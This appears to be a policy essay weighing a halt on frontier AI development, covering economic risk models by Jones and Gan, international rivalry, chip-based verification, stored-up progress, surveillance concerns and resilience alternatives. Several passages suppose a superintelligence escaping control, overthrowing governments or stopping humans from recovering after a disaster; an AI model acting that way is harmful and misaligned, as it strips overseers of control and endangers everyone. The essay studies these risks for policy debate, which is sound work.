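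In a second model all the danger comes at once, when people adopt the AI. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth a year | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth is worth only a small risk, because nobody can enjoy it much more than ordinary wealth. Halving the death rate would justify a much larger risk, because it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra dollars do.

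The researchers' median estimate of 5% is just above the limit for growth alone when γ is 2, and far below the limit that includes longer lives. So the economic case for accepting the risk, like Bostrom's, depends mostly on medical progress. Supporters of a halt can partly answer that people would not need to risk superintelligence if existing AI or more specialized systems could deliver much of that progress. Neither model estimates how likely this is.

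In Jones's model, the effect of giving more weight to future generations depends on what AI brings. If it brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero. If it also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. This is consistent with Bostrom's 2003 argument, because Jones compares adopting the technology with never having it, while Bostrom compares having it sooner with having it later. Concern for the future can therefore count against a permanent ban and still favour a long delay.

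Jones admits that his model leaves out delay for safety research, and says that waiting may be best as long as the risk can still be lowered. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include pauses. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, Houlden reported that a pause was best in some cases.

People could also pay for safety without halting AI research. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's economic output per person. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of national output every year on reducing the danger would be worthwhile, even if we gave no weight to future generations. The result depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk.

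### Gan's model of pacing

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan works out what pacing rules could guarantee, using a model of a leading AI company that divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. The model covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

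Gan divides the monthly hazard rate, the quantity that a risk cap limits, into two parts. *State hazard* is the danger of having a model of a given ability in the world, and it builds up for as long as the model exists. *Step hazard* is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capabilities advance. Safety research reduces both:

hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*),

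where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Each addition of about 0.69 to *S* halves the danger.

Bostrom's models of a late pause leave out state hazard of this kind. Slowing down does not change the total step hazard, because the company still has to make the same capability gains, but it leaves each dangerous model in the world for longer. Slowing down can therefore increase the overall risk if safety research achieves nothing. Gan finds that, in that case, the AI Futures Project's minimum shares for customers and safety research would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, and its lag on the models used for research would raise it by about 17.

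A regulator in the model makes two promises. The first is that the hazard rate will never exceed a ceiling, which Gan sets at about 4.9% a month for three leading companies combined. The second is that no advance will come more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The limit is 12 months because a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leaders stopped.

The two promises may be incompatible. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes and gets all the computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months and all of them take about 17. The deadline allows 30 months, 12 more than the full-speed schedule. If research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, the work would take more than 30 months, and no rule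 could keep both promises.

Gan's solution is to delay development for a year while the company puts all its computing power into safety research. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then follow the original development schedule with an eighth of its total instead of half, and put the rest into safety. This policy keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Between 57% and 69%, Gan does not know whether any policy would work.

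Customers would give up 13% of the value of five years of AI services. They would get no services for the first 30 months, so the loss would feel larger than that figure suggests. The figure is low only because later services would be so much more valuable. It counts only customers' losses and leaves out people who die waiting for a cure. If the regulator could be sure that research was as productive as assumed, a policy with seven and a half months of learning would reduce the loss to 4.1%, with the same 8% risk of catastrophe.

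Gan also uses the model to test Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth" by comparing start dates for a 12-month pause in which the company moves its capabilities research into safety. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its lessons last, the best time to pause is at the beginning, which cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. A later pause is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research much more productive and early lessons also go out of date. When productivity triples and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best date is about nine months in, which leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for pausing at once. So Bostrom may be right about timing, but in this scenario the gain from waiting is small, and waiting too long is dangerous because about three quarters of the full-speed risk comes in the last three months.

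Gan calls these figures "judgments, not estimates" and takes the main ones, including the 75%, from the AI Futures Project. Other forecasters have put the risk at 25%, and AI researchers' estimates are typically lower still. The model also assumes that companies obey the rule and that someone can measure the hazard.

### The missing number

The productivity of safety research is the most important of Gan's inputs and has the weakest support. The AI Futures Project guessed that a system of independent safety reviews would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that system as a one-year pause and calculates from the drop in risk that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger, or about 64% in a year. In Bostrom's formula, that rate justifies waiting three years if the risk today is 50%, but waiting would not be worthwhile at all if research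 removed only 1% of the danger a year.

The value of a delay depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk, and nobody has measured that. Researchers can measure progress on a particular problem, as Anthropic did in its experiment on weak supervisors, but they can't yet say how much such a result lowers the chance of a catastrophe or whether it will hold for much stronger systems.

Minimax regret, which compares how much each choice could lose by being wrong, gives some guidance without that number. Suppose that the risk today is 20%, a little above the mean in the 2023 survey, and that it will fall by either 1% or 50% a year. Bostrom's model gives these life expectancies, in years:

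| | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1,120 | 1,120 |
| Wait 2.6 years | 1,060 | 1,271 |

People who wait lose 60 years of life expectancy if research turns out to be slow, while people who launch at once lose 151 years if it turns out to be fast. Waiting is the better choice by this rule, even though the model includes only people who are already alive and overstates how many of them die each year. With a risk of 5%, however, waiting 2.6 years shortens life expectancy in both cases.

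The premise that the losses from a halt are acceptable is thus much easier to defend if the halt lasts a few years than if it lasts several decades. Supporters of a short halt need only believe that the risk is well above 5% or care a good deal about future generations. If a halt lasted decades, as the draft treaty's might, people alive today could lose far more. Its supporters would need evidence that safety research was making progress during the halt, or a strong commitment to people who do not exist yet.

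## Whether a halt would work, and the alternative of resilience

The case for a halt also depends on whether a halt would work without causing a comparable catastrophe. If American companies stopped and a less careful developer built superintelligence a year later, people would have given up the benefits without removing the danger.

### Rival countries

In 2023 Barten and Meindertsma, who each lead a group that campaigns on AI risk, suggested that the United States and Britain pause first, because the leading companies were there, and negotiate a treaty afterwards. Pausing first looks riskier now that Chinese developers are close behind. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple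 of years to catch up. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, by the commentator Parekh (2026), puts the American lead at three to six months and expects it to grow to nine.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Cottier and Bye estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028 (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, 2026). According to Somala and Bye, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030 (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026). Yew and Wen argue that China's rapidly growing electricity supply could help it narrow the gap (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, 2026), but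 China still needs the chips.

Chinese companies have stayed close behind American ones partly by using American technology. According to Parekh, they used smuggled Nvidia chips, rented others just outside China, and trained their models on the outputs of American ones. In November 2026 the US government and American AI companies moved to block all three. If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese developers would have nothing better to copy, so they might catch up within months and then advance more slowly. The six-month estimate covers only catching up, and nobody knows how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

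Theft could shorten the gap further. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarizes an interview with Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board. Christiano thinks that without a slowdown, there is a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He worries that China could steal such a system halfway through its development, and that American companies could then no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Because of this rivalry, he wants the companies to pause work on algorithms until they can protect their models and research.

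### Do rivals have to race?

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma it is often compared to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, while in a stag hunt, each does best by cooperating as long as the others do too. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both hold back.

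To see how this works, suppose that a world order led by your country is worth 100, one led by the rival 50, a mixed one 75, and extinction 0. Suppose also that if both countries race, each is equally likely to finish first. With these invented values, the expected results for your country are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9 × 75 = 67.5 | 0.4 × 50 = 20 |
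| You race | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | (50 + 20) / 2 = 35 |

A government should race to develop AI only if its rival does, so each government mainly needs to be confident that the other will show restraint.

This hopeful result depends on the risk being high. If the chance of extinction is 5% when either country races and 1% when both hold back, racing against a rival that holds back is worth 95, while holding back too is worth only 74. Each country then races whatever the other does, although both would do slightly better if neither raced (74 instead of 71). This is a prisoner's dilemma, and they can escape it only through an enforceable agreement. Leaders who share the typical AI researcher's estimate would need inspections, while leaders who thought the risk was close to 50% might need little more than reassurance. Leaders who saw no danger would not want an agreement.

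### Rival companies

Competition between companies within a country is easier to manage, because a government can bind them all at once. Some of their leaders seem willing. According to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's call to pace frontier development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it more cautiously; the White House, however, pushed back. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving told Reed that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be able to slow frontier development substantially.

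Without a common rule, a careful company has to decide whether to stop alone. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) would prefer a global pause, ideally lasting decades, but opposes the view that careful companies must stop whatever their competitors do. If no global pause is possible, he wants them to stay ahead until the last moment, then pause together for as many months as their lead allows, using their almost superintelligent models for alignment research. He admits this is dangerous, but a company that stops early gives up those months, and its competitors remain as dangerous as before.

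### Verifying a halt

Verification would focus on chips because frontier training takes thousands of them, and they are expensive, specialized and made by very few manufacturers. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would first find existing chips using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence and surprise inspections. They would track new chips from the factory. At data centres, they would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones. For medium-sized training runs, they would also check that developers used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be a sign of forbidden research.

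Large data centres are hard to hide. Cottier and Bye worked mainly from satellite images, which show even the demolition of villages to make room for the Horinger site. A few hundred chips in an ordinary building are much harder to find. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so inspectors cannot ignore old chips just because new ones will soon outnumber them.

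Better algorithms make inspection harder every year. The computing power needed for a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a dangerous system that needed 100,000 chips today (an invented figure) would need about 400 after five years and two after ten. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing power needed by as much as roughly two years of typical progress would.

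Carlsmith uses a similar estimate, that the computing power needed halves every eight months, to work out how soon a secret project could catch up with a frontier that stood still. If the project has a fraction *f* of the leader's computing power, it takes

8 × log₂(1/*f*) months.

A project with 10% of the leader's power would need about 27 months, and one with 1% would need about 53. The halving time could be from 5 to 14 months, so the project with 10% might need between 17 and 47 months.

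The formula gives 31 months for a rival with 7%, which is Horinger's share of Colossus 2. That is about five times as long as the estimate by Scher and colleagues. This check is crude because the 7% compares two sites rather than two countries, but it suggests that cutting off smuggled chips, rented chips and copied outputs could gain a good deal of time.

A halt would probably slow progress on algorithms too, because fewer people would work on them and experiments also need chips. AI that automates research could speed it up. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could enforce the treaty's ban on algorithmic research, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Carlsmith is more doubtful, because the United States could check that China was not building a data centre far more easily than it could check that no Chinese laboratory was secretly improving algorithms.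 He concludes that a large coalition could probably prevent dangerous development for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

Countries also need a way to respond if one of them throws the inspectors out. Sanctions might not be enough, and the last resort would be to sabotage or bomb that country's data centres. Carlsmith mentions the idea of building approved data centres where other countries could easily attack them, so that nobody would gain much by cheating. This might deter violations, but an attack could start a war between nuclear powers, which is the clearest way a halt could cause a catastrophe comparable to the one it is meant to prevent.

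### Stored-up progress

Chips and ideas could accumulate during a halt, and developers could use them all at once when it ended. Suppose that a halt lasts three years, that the largest developer's stock of chips doubles every year, and that algorithms become three times as efficient every year. The first big training run after the halt would then have the equivalent of

2³ × 3³ = 216

times as much computing power as the last one before it. Without the halt, developers would have covered the same distance through several generations of models, and people could have found the faults in each generation before the next arrived.

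After a three-year pause, AI capabilities would jump only to about where they would have been anyway, and safety researchers would have had that extra time to prepare. Governments could also make the jump smaller by letting research restart in stages. Carlsmith would rather require approval for each new level of capability than have a single long pause after which the race resumes.

Limiting the stock of chips would also help. The draft treaty leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using today's models, but this would let a country that broke the treaty move quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. However, people would then lose much of the AI they already use.

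wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, predicts the opposite of a sudden jump. On this account, recent progress depends on a boom in investment, and once a pause broke the momentum, investors might not come back. This conflicts with the fear of stored-up progress, because if investment collapsed there would be few new chips to store. The collapse need not be complete either, since companies could still sell the models they have. Irving told Reed that businesses could spend years learning to make better use of them.

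### Surveillance and concentrated power

At a conference in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing such a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*.

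Hodak's objection is weak against a short-term limit on huge training runs, which mainly requires inspectors to watch chip factories and data centres. It is much stronger against a ban on research, because governments would have to know what thousands of scientists were working on. The longer a halt lasts, the more it depends on controlling research and small stocks of chips.

The power to decide when work may resume could also be abused. Within one country, a regulator can hold this power without controlling the technology, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. Rival countries have no such neutral body. To judge whether an American system was safe, an international agency might need to see how it worked, and the US government would expect any Chinese staff to pass the secrets on. Governments might avoid this problem by merging their projects,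 or one country might impose the halt on everyone else by force. Either way, someone would gain enormous power. The blogger thedavidsj warns in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* that control over the world's computing power could produce a permanent authoritarian society.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. In an earlier work, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rated the dangers of four possible futures:

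| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rivals threaten to sabotage each other | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The two people who made these judgments favour a halt, but they rate the danger of a lasting bad regime the same for a halt as for light regulation. The argument for a halt therefore has to rest on the other dangers, above all loss of control.

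Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several bodies and adding sunset clauses, under which their powers expire unless governments renew them. Sunset clauses protect against abuse, but they could also end a halt before anyone had shown that superintelligence was safe.

### Could a temporary halt become permanent?

In November 2026, Bostrom worried that a temporary halt might never end. wolajacy goes further and calls never developing superintelligence "a fate worse than even a moderate existential risk". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter minds, but they deny that the choice is between now and never. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) also thinks a very long stop is unlikely, because people will hardly forget about a technology with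 such large benefits. She compares those who worry about one to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again.

Permanent stagnation would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition if it prevented humanity from reaching most of its potential. Cremer and Kemp reject that definition, but anyone who accepts it has to apply precaution to a halt as well as to AI research.

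How likely would permanence have to be to outweigh the benefit of a halt? Suppose that a halt lowers the risk of extinction from 5% to 1%, and that a future without superintelligence would be worth half as much as one with it. If *q* is the chance that the halt becomes permanent, the halt is worthwhile when

0.99 × (1 − 0.5*q*) > 0.95,

which means when *q* is below about 8%. If the halt lowers the risk from 20% to 1%, the limit rises to 38%. These figures are invented, but they show that even a fairly small chance of permanence matters if the risk from AI is modest.

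Earlier halts offer little evidence that a halt would be permanent. The pauses in biology that began in 1974 and 2014 both ended within four years, and although the 2026 ban on gain-of-function funding has no end date, a later government can lift it. Stagnation would be permanent only if no future generation could reverse the decision. The most likely cause would be a regime too powerful for anyone to remove, so concentrated power is a more serious danger than an ordinary law that stays in force too long.

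### Resilience instead of a halt

Some critics of a halt would rather make society better at absorbing failures and recovering from them. The best-known case for this is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because organizations adapted slowly. They expect people to keep control of AI through familiar methods such as monitoring, audits and limits on what a system may do. They also doubt that anyone would put a system in charge of something important before it had proved reliable at smaller tasks.

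Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers, because such rules are hard to enforce and make society depend on a handful of systems that could all fail. They recommend strengthening defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, requiring companies to report accidents, and protecting whistleblowers. These measures are useful whether or not superintelligence is close.

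Events since then support parts of their argument. Irving finds that people are still far from making full use of existing models, which fits the prediction of slow adoption. Constantin reports that Hugging Face used AI to fight back when it was attacked, which was a success for resilience in one respect.

But the agents reached the internet without first earning anyone's trust in small tasks. AI companies also adopt their own models almost immediately, as the share of Anthropic's code written by Claude shows. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore does little to delay AI that improves AI. The AI Futures Project had already objected in 2025 that AI was spreading faster than Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged. Christiano adds that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would have little chance of matching or controlling.

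Scher and colleagues think defence will fail against at least some dangers. Biological weapons, for instance, may be much cheaper to make than to defend against. Defenders might eventually win in other areas, for example by securing all critical computer systems, but attackers could get capable AI before that work is finished.

Resilience also assumes that people remain in control after a disaster. They can restore a power grid after a cyberattack, but they may be unable to recover if an AI system actively prevents it. Resilience is a poor substitute for a halt if superintelligence could escape control abruptly. It is better suited to limited accidents and to gradual disempowerment, which a halt would do little to stop. Governments could also combine a halt with resilience. Hendrycks would have companies use the pause to make their models more secure and help repair weaknesses in critical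 infrastructure.

### Fuller, Kahn and the proactionary principle

Fuller makes a bolder case for resilience. In a 2016 essay for the IEET, he argues that humanity lacks the power to create a weapon that would kill everyone, and is strong enough to recover from its mistakes. He draws on Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist at RAND who asked how people could rebuild after a nuclear war that killed a quarter to a half of the world's population. Kahn wanted people to develop the technologies they would need the day after.

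Fuller claims that this was politically easier than unilateral disarmament, and that it brought benefits even though the war never came. He traces the internet to plans for a communication network that would survive an attack on the telephone system. He would rather have a society that is easy to repair after any disaster than one built to withstand only the disasters people expect, because the worst disaster may come from a combination of trends that are harmless on their own.

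The point about unexpected disasters is a good one, and better defences may well have useful by-products. But in Kahn's scenario half to three quarters of humanity survives, and the survivors face no enemy cleverer than themselves. A loss of control over superintelligence might leave nobody to rebuild, or leave survivors who were no longer free to do so. Fuller offers no evidence that humanity is incapable of causing its own extinction, and the progress of AI since 2016 makes this incapacity harder to assume. Governments in the Cold War also negotiated to prevent a nuclear war, rather than relying on recovery alone.

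The transhumanist philosopher Max More proposed the "proactionary principle", which Fuller has developed further. It starts from the freedom to innovate, because few people recognized the importance of the most important inventions at the time. Under the principle, anyone who proposes a restriction must justify it and count the lost opportunities as well as the direct costs. People should also judge risks by the available science instead of popular fears, and match their measures to the probability and size of the harm.

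More's principle would rule out many halts, but not all. Someone with good evidence of a 5% chance of extinction could defend a halt as proportionate under More's test. His principle differs from the precautionary principle mainly when the evidence is inconclusive, because More would then let the work continue. That is sensible when people can learn from a failed experiment and try again, but much harder to defend when the developer holds most of the evidence and one failure could be irreversible.

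### Which objections apply to every halt

Rivalry is mainly an argument against a halt by one country. If the United States and China halted together, each country's nearest competitor would stop too, although other countries would have to join within a few years. A single country could still benefit from a short pause to secure its models against theft or, if it already has a lead, to use that time for safety research.

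The fear of permanent stagnation applies mostly to a halt that has no end condition or an impossible one, such as certainty that AI is safe. A realistic condition and regular reviews would address much of this fear, but they would not stop a powerful enforcement body from refusing to give up control.

Better algorithms and hidden research weaken any halt. Both matter more each year, so they damage a halt of decades much more than one of two or three years. Any international halt also needs a way to respond to a country that cheats, which carries some risk of conflict. Progress that builds up during a halt and is released when it ends is a problem for every halt too, but governments can reduce it by restarting in stages.

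A joint halt of a few years by the United States and China withstands these objections best. Both governments would still have to take the danger seriously enough to let each other's inspectors in, and neither did when Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty.
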